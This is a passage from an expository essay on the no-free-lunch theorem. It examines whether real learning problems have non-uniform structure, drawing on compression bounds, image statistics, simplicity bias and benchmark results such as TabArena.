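6. The algorithms they use therefore tend to beat the alternatives on the problems that arise.

Step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2, because the theorem doesn't rule out ties under other distributions. Giraud-Carrier and Provost knew this, since Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite them for the point that the theorem doesn't require a uniform distribution. Step 3 also needs the converse proved earlier, that when every case has a definite label, algorithms tie on all training sets only under the uniform distribution.

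Even with that premise, the difference in step 3 may be tiny. Suppose all 256 functions about oatmeal are equally probable, except that one is a billionth more probable and another a billionth less. The weak assumption is then true, but every algorithm's expected error is still within a billionth of 1/2. So the weak assumption, taken literally, is almost impossible to deny but explains almost nothing. The argument works only if the distribution is far from uniform in a way that affects the labels of unseen cases.

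Step 5 is easy to overlook. A bank may know a great deal about the fraud it faces and still buy a standard algorithm that doesn't use that knowledge. Step 6 also relies on the process staying much the same, because knowledge of last year's problems doesn't help if next year's are of a different kind.

In lecture slides, Sterkenburg gives the weak assumption as an example of the claim that the structure of the universe happens to match the biases of our algorithms. As worded, though, the weak assumption doesn't include that claim, because a non-uniform distribution could just as well favour algorithms that nobody uses. The argument introduces the match only at steps 4 and 5. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object that the argument's supporters must still justify the distribution they postulate.

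### Possible differences and usable ones

The weak assumption makes it possible for one algorithm to be better than another, but it doesn't tell a user which one to pick. Suppose a user knows that the real task distribution is one of two, but not which one. Under the first, algorithm A is wrong on 20% of unseen cases and algorithm B on 80%, and under the second the figures are reversed. The weak assumption is true either way, but for this user each algorithm has an expected error of 50%, the same as under the uniform distribution.

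Suppose the user is 60% confident that the real distribution favours A. Choosing A then has an expected error of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. At 90% confidence, it falls to 0.26. Even slight knowledge helps, so the strong assumption can hold to varying degrees.

Wolpert showed more generally that there are as many task distributions, suitably weighted, on which A beats B as there are on which B beats A. He concluded that uniform distributions and the results about them "are the average case". This is because an algorithm's expected error is an average of its errors on the individual functions, weighted by the task distribution. Averaging the expected error over many task distributions therefore gives the same result as averaging the distributions first. If all task distributions are treated alike, their average is the uniform distribution, and every algorithm's expected error is again 1/2.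 Excluding the uniform distribution itself doesn't change this result, because it is only one of infinitely many.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weights on distributions need a defence as much as equal weights on functions do. That seems right, but it doesn't help a user who has only the weak assumption. To prefer A to B, the user needs some reason to think that A does better than B on the real distribution.

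### Explicit and implicit knowledge

Suppose a repair shop receives control panels that each have three switches and a lamp. The learning problem is to find out which of the eight switch settings light the lamp. According to the manufacturer's sales figures, there are three kinds of wiring:

- in 60% of panels, the lamp lights whenever switch 1 is up;
- in 30%, it lights whenever switches 1 and 2 are both up;
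- in 10%, it lights whenever switches 1 and 3 are both up.

A technician who has these figures knows the task distribution explicitly. She raises switch 1 alone, and the lamp stays dark. This rules out the most common wiring and leaves the other two with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. She therefore predicts that the lamp will light if she also raises switch 2 and stay dark if she raises switch 3 instead.

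Her older colleague has never seen the sales figures. Out of habit, he first supposes that the lamp depends on switch 1 alone, then on 1 and 2, then on 1 and 3, and he predicts with the first wiring that fits his tests. Whatever tests they have run, he makes the same yes/no predictions as she does. He couldn't state a single percentage, but the order in which he tries the wirings contains all the information he needs. The rats that link sickness to food rather than to electric shocks have similar implicit knowledge. Most learning algorithms also have it if the strong assumption is true of them, since their code contains a preference for some rules over others but no list of probabilities.

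Explicit knowledge is realistic for a narrow source of problems, such as panels from one factory. For learning problems in general, Giraud-Carrier acknowledged in 2008 that there was "no known characterization" of real-life classification tasks. Theorists sometimes assume explicit knowledge anyway, to see what would follow. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, Liu and Guyon (2021) consider an adviser who recommends algorithms for tasks drawn from a "meta-distribution". They assume that the adviser knows this distribution perfectly, as if after a very large number of training tasks, and ask when the adviser can benefit from earlier tasks.

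Allowing implicit knowledge makes the strong assumption more plausible but harder to test. Whenever an algorithm succeeds, someone can say that its designer must have known the distribution implicitly. Without separate evidence that the designer had this knowledge, the assumption only redescribes the success and doesn't explain it. For example, the older technician might say in advance which wirings would fool him, and the shop could then check how often such panels come in.

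### What counts as a useful approximation?

Giraud-Carrier's slides compare a learned model with the true distribution by "some appropriate distance measure", without choosing one. *Log loss* is a precise measure for probabilistic predictions. If a forecaster gives probability q to the correct label, the loss is log₂(1/q) bits. A fifty-fifty forecast always has a loss of 1 bit. A 90% forecast has a loss of 0.15 bits when it is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong.

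Let P be the true task distribution and Q the one that a user assumes. Suppose that Q gives every target function at least c times its true probability:

Q(f) ≥ c × P(f) for every f.

Two forecasters, one using P and the other using Q, now predict the same series of cases. After each prediction they see the correct label and update their probabilities. The probability that P gives to a whole series of labels is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit the series, and the same goes for Q. Each term in the sum for Q is at least c times the matching term for P, so Q(series) ≥ c × P(series). Because the probabilities of successive labels multiply, a forecaster's losses add up to log₂ of 1 over the probability of the series. The extra loss from using Q is therefore

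log₂(1/Q(series)) − log₂(1/P(series)) = log₂(P(series)/Q(series)) ≤ log₂(1/c).

This bound doesn't depend on the number of cases. If c is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, using Q takes at most 20 extra bits in total. Over a million cases, that is 0.00002 bits per case. The mixture in the previous section that gave simple rules a one-in-a-million chance approximates a world with only simple rules this well. A user can therefore be extremely sceptical about simple rules and still lose very little if they turn out to be the only ones.

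Suppose the technician in the repair shop misreads the sales figures and swaps the 60% and the 10%. The lowest ratio of assumed to true probability is then 10/60, so c is 1/6 and the mistake increases her loss on any panel by at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. She may make one or two wrong predictions before she has enough test results to correct them.

A similar guarantee covers plain yes/no predictions. Suppose a user always predicts the label more probable under Q. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so the user makes at most log₂(1/Q(f)) mistakes when f is the truth. If the true probability of f is 1/8, someone who uses P makes at most 3 mistakes. Someone whose Q(f) is too low by a factor of 2²⁰ makes at most 23, which is about 0.002% of 1,048,576 cases.

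With only the eight switch settings, a guarantee of at most 23 mistakes is worthless. A guarantee of at most 20 extra bits is worthless too, because someone who answers fifty-fifty every time loses only 8 bits. So how good an approximation has to be depends on how much data the user will see.

A user also doesn't strictly need a good value of c, because the best yes/no predictions only require each probability to be on the correct side of 1/2.

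### Approximations with the wrong structure

Some approximations look accurate but are useless. Suppose there are 1,048,576 cases and only two possible rules, both equally likely: a case is a yes exactly when it has a certain attribute, or exactly when it lacks it. Before any data arrive, every case has a 50% chance of being a yes. A user who assumes the uniform distribution also gives every case a 50% chance, and so is exactly right about each case taken singly.

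Under the true distribution, one label determines all the others, so a forecaster who uses that distribution loses 1 bit in total. Under the uniform distribution, the labels are independent, so a forecaster who uses it learns nothing about one label from another and loses 1,048,576 bits. The uniform distribution gives each label the right probability but leaves out the dependence between labels that makes learning possible.

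An approximation can also leave out the truth. Many staircases have a lamp with a switch at each end, and flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. If a panel has this wiring, the lamp is lit when exactly one of switches 1 and 2 is up. Suppose a technician considers only the eight rules from the oatmeal example: the lamp follows one switch, does the opposite of one switch, or is always on or always off. Each rule is wrong for exactly four of the eight settings. The technician's assumed distribution gives the true wiring probability zero, so c is zero and there is no limit on the loss.

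She could protect herself by putting half of her probability on the simple rules and spreading the other half evenly over all 256 functions. She would then lose at most 1 bit when a simple rule is true and at most 9 bits otherwise. But once her tests have refuted all the simple rules, she is left with the uniform distribution and can do no better than guess. To learn the staircase wiring from a few tests, she must start by giving it noticeably more probability than the average function.

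### How the two assumptions differ from similar ones

The word "assumption" causes some confusion. In a 2005 blog post, *Watchword*, the machine-learning researcher John Langford distinguished three meanings: a bias, the "if" part of a theorem, and something that people take to be true but cannot verify. The weak and strong assumptions are mainly of the last kind. The strong assumption is a claim about the world and what people know of it, so it differs from a bias, which is a property of an algorithm.

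Langford's example of an unverifiable assumption is the standard assumption that all examples are independent draws from one source. It concerns the examples within a single learning problem and can hold even when learning is impossible. Suppose a kitchen picks each morning's bowl at random from a fixed menu, and tosses a coin once for each kind of bowl to decide whether that kind will always be tasty. The bowls are independent draws from one source, but the eater can't use the kinds already tried to predict whether the others are tasty. In the repair shop, the technician chooses her tests deliberately, so they aren't independent draws, but her knowledge of the wirings still helps her.

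The task distribution describes how common each problem is, but not whether successive problems are independent. Liu and Guyon add independence as a separate assumption. It often fails in practice, for instance when one company sends a consultant ten similar problems in a row.

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is more specific than either assumption. Lattimore and Hutter argue for a non-uniform distribution that gives more weight to functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, those that a short computer program can produce. The weak assumption doesn't require simple functions to be more likely. A manufacturer of tamper-proof locks might avoid every simple wiring, which would make complicated ones far more common. If the technician had the list of those wirings, the strong assumption would also hold for her, and a preference for simple rules would mislead her.

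The uniformity of nature is the old idea that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The name is confusing here, because nature is not uniform in this sense under a uniform task distribution, where the observed labels give no information about the others. A non-uniform task distribution doesn't guarantee resemblance either. Suppose a cook always makes exactly four of the eight kinds of oatmeal tasty and chooses the four at random. If an eater who knows this tries three kinds and all are nasty, four of the remaining five must be tasty, so the eater should expect the next to be tasty, with probability 4/5, even though every bowl so far was nasty.

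The uniformity of nature doesn't tell the eater which pattern to expect, even though the cook's habit could itself be called a uniformity, since the number of tasty kinds never changes. In that sense, the principle is true of almost any world with a pattern in it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar point with a riddle of the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Even if we knew that extending past patterns into the future was justified, we would still have to choose among them, because past data always contain several patterns that lead to different predictions. The uniformity of nature therefore can't replace the strong assumption, which requires some knowledge of which patterns are likely.

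Giraud-Carrier moves quickly between the two assumptions in his slides. He says that everyone has deep-rooted notions of which functions are bizarre, and concedes, with Hume, that these notions have no rational basis. He then argues that if we could make only one assumption, it would have to be that induction is valid, since science depends on it, as does anyone who steps onto a bridge without worrying that it will collapse. This may well explain why people accept the weak assumption so readily, but it doesn't show that their notions of which functions are bizarre match the real task distribution.

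### Closed and open worlds

Researchers also disagree, often without noticing, about how much they can assume about the whole range of problems. Giraud-Carrier describes two attitudes to classification problems, in which the labels are categories such as "spam" and "not spam".

Under the *closed classification world assumption*, the tasks likely to occur form a well-defined subset of all possible tasks. The designer of a new algorithm then has to show that it beats others on that subset, and a user can pick any algorithm that does well there. Under the *open classification world assumption*, the set of tasks has no presumed structure. The designer has to describe as precisely as possible the class of tasks on which the new algorithm does better, and the user needs a way to tell which algorithm suits their task.

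The closed view resembles the strong assumption applied to machine learning as a whole. It lets a user choose an algorithm before learning anything about the particular task. Under the open view, the user needs knowledge about each task, such as where the data come from and what sort of rule produced them. A hospital's staff might have no opinion about learning problems in general but good reasons to expect that the risk of a certain disease rises steadily with age.

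Giraud-Carrier illustrates how algorithms differ in their range with an experiment on all 256 yes/no tasks that have three yes/no attributes, the same functions as in the oatmeal example. A set of algorithms covers a task if at least one of them does better than chance on it. Of the 26 algorithms tested, a set of 7 covered every task that the full set did. On the other 9 tasks, none of the 26 did better than chance. The experiment counts each function once, so it doesn't show how often those 9 tasks would come up in practice.

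According to Giraud-Carrier, the research community tends to take the closed view out of habit. Researchers usually test a new algorithm on collections of data sets, such as the one at the University of California, Irvine, and recommend it if it does well. This is reasonable if the collection represents the tasks that will occur, but nobody can check that without a description of real-life tasks. Giraud-Carrier complains that designers promote algorithms on limited evidence and leave users to find out whether the results hold elsewhere. Even when a designer removes a known weakness from an old algorithm, someone still has to determine which applications the new version is good for.

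Provost's talk at the 2005 workshop dealt with the same problem. Langford summarised it in another blog post, *Do you believe in induction?*, where he called the no-free-lunch theorem the most complicated known way to say that learning requires a bias. He wrote that in practice the average that matters is over the problems people actually encounter, and that a prediction algorithm may well succeed on those. Nobody can work out that set of problems by pure thought, so researchers have to run experiments.

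An experiment of this kind can give a user a reason to choose an algorithm without estimating the task distribution, P(f). Suppose algorithm A beats algorithm B on 80 of 100 problems. If those problems are independent draws from the process that will supply the next one, A's chance of beating B on it is about 80%, give or take 8 percentage points. Langford questioned that condition, warning that success on the last 100 problems may be no evidence of success on the next. He compared trust in a good general-purpose algorithm to the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, which people hold for inductive reasons and cannot prove. The inductive evidence for the sunrise is stronger, however, because the sun has a far longer record than any learning algorithm.

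## Are real learning problems non-uniform, and why would they be?

A single dataset can provide evidence for the weak assumption, even though we can't list every learning problem and count how often each one arises. If all target functions were equally probable, yes/no labels would behave like tosses of a fair coin, and a long series of tosses almost never has a short description. A dataset whose labels do have a short description is therefore evidence against the uniform distribution.

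### Kolmogorov complexity and the counting bound

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses usually can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes K(x) by at most a constant that depends on the two languages but not on x.

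Most strings are complex because there are so few short programs. Say that a string of n bits is compressible by k bits if some program of at most n − k bits outputs it. There are fewer than 2^(n − k + 1) such programs, and each outputs at most one string. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if all of them are equally likely,

P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1 − k).

The chance of saving 10 bits is at most 1 in 512, and the chance of saving 100 bits is less than 1 in 10²⁹, however long the string is.

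Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed for every string, but compressing a file gives an upper bound on it, provided that the decompression program is counted too, since that program could otherwise contain the data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, calculated such bounds for a set of Amazon reviews and for LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. The standard program bzip2 compressed the reviews to 393.2 MB and the recordings to 8.36 GB. In both cases, the chance of uniformly random data compressing that far is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000,000. When they randomly shuffled the data, the compressed sizes rose to 836.7 MB and 9.69 GB, so the savings did not come only from a wasteful file format.

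In a learning problem, though, the reviews and recordings are the cases, not the labels. The no-free-lunch theorem holds whatever structure the cases have, because it requires only the labelling to be uniform. Testing the weak assumption therefore means compressing the labels.

### How a classifier becomes a code for labels

Suppose two people both have the images in a dataset, and one wants to send the other the labels. With C classes, a direct code takes log₂ C bits per label. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, has 50,000 training images, so its labels take about 166,000 bits, or 21 kB. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images but 100 classes, so its labels take about 332,000 bits.

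A trained classifier gives each possible label a probability, and arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to write the labels in a shorter code. Each label takes about as many bits as the classifier's log loss on it. A label with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, compared with 3.32 bits in the direct code for ten classes. Labels that the classifier gets wrong take more bits, but the code still reproduces them exactly.

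The receiver needs the classifier too, so its description counts towards the total. Goldblum and colleagues derive the inequality

K(Y | X)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c)/n.

K(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the labels Y given the cases X, and n is the number of labels. CE is the classifier's average log loss in natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. K(p) is the complexity of the classifier p, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. K(p) is fixed, so it adds fewer bits per label as the dataset grows. Any classifier that predicts better than guessing will therefore compress the labels if there are enough of them.

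The classifiers were neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called weights. Writing out all the weights could take more space than the labels. Goldblum and colleagues therefore trained each network so that between 250 and 5,000 numbers determined all its weights, and then rounded those numbers. The program containing the network's design and the decoder took about 2.5 kB.

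They tried this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of tables from OpenML, a public repository. Before compressing the labels of a table, they discarded cases until all its classes were the same size. Without this step, a table in which 95% of patients are healthy would compress well even if none of its columns helped to predict who is ill. For most of the tables, the compressed labels took far less space than the direct code. The savings on both CIFAR datasets were also large, even after counting the size of the network and the program.

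An example with invented figures shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 has an average log loss of 1.5 bits, and its compressed weights and the program take 20,000 bits each. The total is 75,000 bits for the labels plus 40,000 for the weights and program, or 115,000 bits, which is about 51,000 fewer than the direct code. By the counting bound, the chance that uniformly random labels would allow such a saving is less than 1 in 10^15,000. Overfitting can't produce a false result, because a classifier that had memorised the labels would need a description long enough to contain them.

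### A no-free-lunch theorem about compression

Goldblum and colleagues used the same inequality to prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own, Theorem 3.1. It concerns n cases whose labels come uniformly at random from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2/n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c).

The term ln C is the log loss from giving every class the same probability. On random labels, a classifier can reduce the total loss by only about as many bits as its description contains. Otherwise, the classifier and the code together would compress the labels further than the counting bound allows. For example, with 50,000 labels in ten classes, a classifier with a 20,000-bit description can save at most about 0.4 bits per label, so its average loss is at least about 2.92 bits, compared with 3.32 for uniform guessing.

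Wolpert and Schaffer's theorem is about the error on unseen cases, averaged over all labellings. Theorem 3.1 covers every case in the dataset, including the training examples, and holds for almost every individual labelling. It allows a large classifier to fit random labels. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image dataset with random ones. Popular neural networks still learned the training labels almost perfectly, which is consistent with Theorem 3.1 if the networks' weights stored the labels. The same networks had a high error on new images.

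### Structure in the cases and structure in the labels

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the same images with either true or random labels, and the networks generalised only from the true ones. The images were equally orderly in both cases, so measuring the inputs alone can't establish that a problem is learnable.

Many measurements of real data are of this kind. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) reviews several for images. In the 1990s, Ruderman and Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and measured how much the brightness varied at coarse and fine scales. The variation at spatial frequency k was proportional to 1/k^(2 − η), with η = 0.19. The distribution of contrast also kept its shape when they averaged blocks of up to 32 × 32 pixels, so the pictures were statistically the same at each of these scales.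 When Ruderman then made every pixel either black or white, η changed only to 0.20.

Ruderman explained this with a model in which someone drops cardboard shapes, each painted a single shade of grey, at random on the ground. Two nearby points probably lie on the same shape, so they usually have the same brightness. The pattern looks the same at every scale if the shapes come in a suitable range of sizes. Real scenes are similar, because neighbouring points often belong to the same object and share its material and lighting.

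More recently, Levi and Oz found related patterns in image datasets used to train classifiers, including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They split the variation among images into components and ranked these by size. The sizes followed a power law over most of the range, whereas for images made of uncorrelated random pixels, the components were all about the same size.

Batterman and Woodward argue that neural networks succeed on images because they exploit this kind of structure. But they think correlations between pairs of pixels can only help show whether two pixels belong to the same object. Telling a dog from a cat takes relations among three or more pixels. The power law that Levi and Oz measured comes from pairwise correlations, and they found the same law in artificial data with no other structure. The law shows that images are not random noise but is weak evidence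 about their labels.

Batterman and Woodward also observe that few photographs show anything halfway between a cat and a dog. If cases fall into well-separated groups and people give everything in a group the same label, an algorithm needs only a few labelled examples from each group.

Christopher Thornton had already measured something similar in *There is No Free Lunch but the Starter is Cheap* (1999). He took 16 popular datasets and checked how often a case had the same label as the case most similar to it. The average was 85%, and individual datasets ranged from 62% to 100%. With two classes and labels assigned by coin toss, the figure would be about 50%. However, it can also be high just because one label is common. If 90% of cases have the same label, two cases picked at random will have the same label 82% of the time. Goldblum and colleagues avoided this problem by making the classes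 in their tables equal in size.

### Which problems end up in a repository?

People mostly collect these datasets because they expect the labels to be predictable. Suppose a company records what its employees eat for lunch, tries to predict who will resign, and finds no connection. It will probably delete the table rather than publish it. The datasets in repositories therefore show that the problems people choose to pose and keep are structured, but not that all possible problems are, or even all the problems people have tried.

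But selection can't be the whole explanation. If every problem came from the uniform distribution, people would have to search more than 10^15,000 datasets to expect to find one with labels as compressible as those in the invented CIFAR-10 example. Some source of problems must therefore be structured. We can't tell from the repositories how large a share of problems comes from such sources, because the repositories would look much the same if only one problem in a thousand were structured and people kept only those.

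The unknown share matters less for the weak assumption as Giraud-Carrier and Provost worded it, because people are part of the process that presents learning problems, and their habit of asking answerable questions itself helps make the task distribution non-uniform. But it matters a great deal to someone with a new kind of problem that nobody has yet found to be learnable. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for all datasets. They also think their compression was far from optimal, so the datasets they tested probably have more structure than they could measure.

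Some real problems have almost no usable structure. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) gives the example of cryptography, which aims to produce patterns that look random. Encrypted data can have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program and a short key may be enough to produce a long encrypted file from a simple message. But the cipher's designers try to ensure that nobody can find the key from the file, so labels of this kind would be compressible in principle and still impossible to predict in practice. The compression of CIFAR labels is better evidence of learnability, because it used an ordinary classifier found by training.

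### Laws of physics

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick trace the structure of real problems to physics. With n yes/no attributes there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible target functions, and describing a typical one takes 2ⁿ bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe when n is above 260. Yet neural networks with only thousands or millions of weights can classify images with a million pixels. The functions people want to learn must therefore be a tiny and unusual minority.

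Lin and colleagues point to several properties of physical systems that would produce such a minority. First, only a few variables interact at a time. Physicists describe a system with a formula for its energy, which corresponds to the logarithm of a probability in machine learning, and each term in the formula usually multiplies at most four variables. Second, things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, a property called locality. Third, many systems have symmetry, such as following the same rule at every place or time.

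Their example is a microphone that records the air pressure at n successive moments. If the formula for the probability of a recording involves at most two readings at a time, it has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 adjustable numbers, or 501,501 for a thousand readings. If only neighbouring readings interact, this falls to 2n, or 2,000. If the rule is also the same at every moment, three numbers are enough.

These properties concern how a label gives rise to a case, for instance how a cat gives rise to a photograph. A learner has to work in the other direction, from the photograph to the probability of "cat". Bayes' theorem, the rule for getting posterior probabilities from prior ones, connects the two directions, so a simple account of how the photographs come about also constrains the labels.

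Lin and colleagues add that many kinds of data arise in steps. In their deliberately simplified example, the first step picks a cat or a dog, the next picks its colouring, shape and posture, and later steps produce an image, move and resize it, and add a background. Describing each step takes only a modest amount of information, even though the final images vary enormously.

The argument from physics is weaker for actual datasets. Lin and colleagues concede that recording only some of the variables of a simple system, or complicated functions of them, generally produces "a mess". Whether locality and the other properties survive depends on the application. A hospital table with columns for age, blood pressure and type of insurance does not resemble a row of neighbouring air-pressure readings. For text, music and drawings, Lin and colleagues argue only that these should resemble the natural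 data that inspired them more than they resemble random functions.

Batterman and Woodward also object that even if the basic formulas of physics are simple, the functions that tell dogs from cats may be very complicated, and Lin and colleagues don't explain how the two are related. They find the measured statistics of images more convincing than the argument from physics. The laws of physics also can't explain by themselves why real problems are learnable, because the computers that encrypt messages obey the same laws as cats and microphones, so those laws allow unlearnable problems too.

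### Random inputs with simple outputs

A process can favour simple results even when its inputs are completely random. Imagine a machine that decides which of the eight kinds of oatmeal are tasty by reading a series of coin tosses, recorded as 0s and 1s:

- if the first two tosses are 00, all eight kinds are nasty;
- if they are 01, all eight are tasty;
- if the first toss is 1, the next eight tosses give the eight labels one by one.

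The coin is fair, but the 256 labellings are not equally probable. An irregular labelling requires nine particular tosses in a row and has probability 1/512. "All nasty" has probability 1/4 + 1/512, which is 129 times as high, because it can also come from just two tosses. Leonid Levin proved a general version of this. When a general-purpose computer runs a random program, the probability that it outputs x is 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor.

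Most processes in nature are not general-purpose computers. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result for them. Anyone who knows how a process works can list all its outputs with their probabilities, and then give the most probable outputs the shortest code words. An output with probability P(x) gets a code word of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so a probable output always has a short description given the process. If the process is itself simple, the output also has a short description on its own. Dingle and his co-authors approximate the result as

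P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK′(x) − b),

where K′(x) is an estimate of complexity from a compression method, and a and b are constants that depend on the process. They expect this to hold if the process is simple and nonlinear, has many possible outputs and far more possible inputs, and doesn't produce many outputs that only look random, like the digits of π.

They tested a standard model of how RNA molecules fold. Fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes accounted for half of all random sequences of 55 letters, and these common shapes were simple. They also found a preference for simple outputs in models of daily rhythms in cells, financial trading and plant growth, where between 0.6% and 3% of outputs accounted for half the inputs.

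In a process that used a 32 × 32 grid of random numbers, fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounted for more than half of the inputs, but the common outputs were not especially simple. This distribution is strongly non-uniform, yet it gives no support to Occam's razor. The grid takes a lot of information to describe, and this information can determine which outputs are common. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) points out that, in general, an arbitrarily complex process could break any link between simplicity and probability. For instance, a designer of the oatmeal machine could make 00 stand for some irregular labelling.

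Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, studied more complicated biological models, including one of how seals' teeth develop. They used a related formula for the probability that a mutation turns one shape into another. Mutations were more likely to produce shapes that were simple or close to the original in every model except perhaps one of protein folding, but the formula rarely passed all three accuracy tests. The researchers write that nobody fully understands which systems favour simple outputs.

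Even where the 2018 formula holds, it only sets an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. Complex outputs may also be more common in total because there are so many more of them. The oatmeal machine, for example, spells out the labels one by one in half of all runs, and nearly all the labellings it produces that way are mixed.

RNA shapes are also very different from learning problems. Applying the result to the task distribution requires assuming that target functions come from a simple process whose inputs are all equally probable. This assumption needs as much defence as the assumption that all target functions are equally probable, and the two are incompatible for any process like the oatmeal machine.

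### How people make problems learnable

Some researchers hold that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this the "flat-footed" view and find it hard to believe as a claim about everything. They also doubt that it does much to explain why machine learning succeeds, though that success may be evidence that the world is simple.

They contrast it with a "constructivist" view, on which people are partly responsible for the simple patterns in their data. Someone assembling a set of bird photographs, for example, will probably throw out the blurred ones, crop the rest to centre the bird, and sort them by species that experts can tell apart. These choices make the labels easier to predict. On this view, researchers do not write the patterns into the data by hand. An image classifier receives only the pixels' colour values and has to find the patterns itself.

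The constructivist view fits carefully prepared datasets better than others. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that people have done little to the internet text that language models learn from beyond marking it as text. They offer the view as a possible direction without endorsing it, and they don't specify how collecting data makes its patterns simple. Researchers could test the view by applying Goldblum and colleagues' method to the same data before and after cleaning. Any improvement in how well the labels compressed would measure how much structure the cleaning had added.

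Thornton's explanation concerns the attributes people choose to record. He distinguishes tasks in which similar cases tend to have the same label from *relational* tasks, in which the label depends on how the attributes relate to one another. The extreme case is the parity task, where the label is yes if an odd number of attributes are yes. Changing any one attribute changes the label, so the most similar cases always have opposite labels, and an algorithm that relies on similarity is always wrong. But a designer can make the task trivial by adding a column that records whether the number of yes attributes is odd.

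According to Thornton, people who design datasets try to make the attributes statistically independent, which tends to eliminate relational effects. The assumption behind similarity-based algorithms would then be right because of how the datasets were designed. He estimates, without giving data, that perhaps 95% of real-world learning problems have at least roughly independent attributes.

Independence doesn't guarantee this, however. In a parity task with three attributes, where all eight combinations are equally common, the attributes are independent, but the label depends only on their relation. The argument works better if designers choose attributes that each help to predict the label. A cardiologist records blood pressure because she already has reason to think it affects the risk of heart disease. But then the algorithm succeeds because she is right about the disease, which no rule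 of dataset design can guarantee.

Thornton also believed he could meet Wolpert's demand for a proof from first principles. He divided tasks into four categories: learnable from similarity, learnable from relations, learnable from a mixture of both, and unlearnable. He argued that if nothing is known about a task, each category should have a probability of one quarter. He concluded that an effective learner should expect to beat chance on half of all problems and do worse than chance on only a quarter.

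Giving four categories equal weight is as much an assumption as giving all target functions equal weight. Thornton mentions that one could instead use two categories, learnable and unlearnable, which would give a different answer. He also counts a task as learnable only if the patterns in the training data continue in the test data. Learners therefore do well on learnable tasks largely by definition, and logic alone can't show that any actual task is learnable.

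The physical and human explanations are compatible, since a cardiologist can choose useful attributes only if some attributes are useful. But they predict different results on new problems. If physical laws are mainly responsible, a dataset from a field that nobody has studied should also be learnable. If people's careful choices are mainly responsible, algorithms should do worse on data that nobody has selected or cleaned.

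Sterkenburg and colleagues also describe a more modest approach of investigating each field separately, and cite Batterman and Woodward's work on images as an example. Such findings could give good reason to trust an algorithm with photographs, but would not be a reason to trust it with hospital records.

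## Which algorithms win on real problems, and what do they assume?

The strong assumption is that practitioners know roughly which problems arise. If that is true, some algorithms should consistently beat others on datasets from unrelated fields. Researchers test this by running many algorithms on many datasets and scoring them on cases held out from training.

### From 179 classifiers to TabArena

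In *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (2014), Manuel Fernández-Delgado and colleagues ran 179 classification algorithms on 121 datasets, most of them from the Irvine collection. Random forests, which classify by a vote among many *decision trees*, came first. Each tree applies a series of tests to single attributes, such as whether a patient is over 60. The best random forest averaged 94.1% of the highest accuracy that any of the 179 algorithms achieved on each dataset. A support vector machine, which separates classes with a smooth boundary, came second with 92.3%.

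The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey objected in 2016 that the comparison had no properly separate test set and left out runs that had crashed. The ranking of the top algorithms is therefore doubtful, but a user who applied one good algorithm to all 121 problems would have lost little accuracy.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a more careful comparison of algorithms on tables, in which each row is a case and each column an attribute. They examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51, discarding duplicates, tables made from images, data generated by a formula, and tables that nobody had published for a real prediction task. For most of the 16 algorithms, they tried 201 settings. They repeatedly hid a third of each dataset, trained on the rest and scored the predictions on the hidden part. The experiments took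 about 15 years of computing time.

TabArena still accepts new entries and ranks them by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 400 points means an algorithm should win about ten comparisons for every one it loses. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition. The table gives some of the October 2026 ratings listed in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The last column is the average gain from switching to whichever entry is best on each dataset.

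| Algorithm | Type | Elo | Comparisons won | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular-L | network trained on artificial tables | 1,957 | 94.6% | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | pretrained network | 1,948 | 94.4% | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | network trained on artificial tables | 1,859 | 91.6% | 7.6% |
| RealMLP, tuned and combined | ordinary neural network | 1,476 | 67.8% | 15.1% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | boosted trees | 1,411 | 61.6% | 17.1% |
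| XGBoost, tuned and combined | boosted trees | 1,359 | 56.2% | 17.8% |

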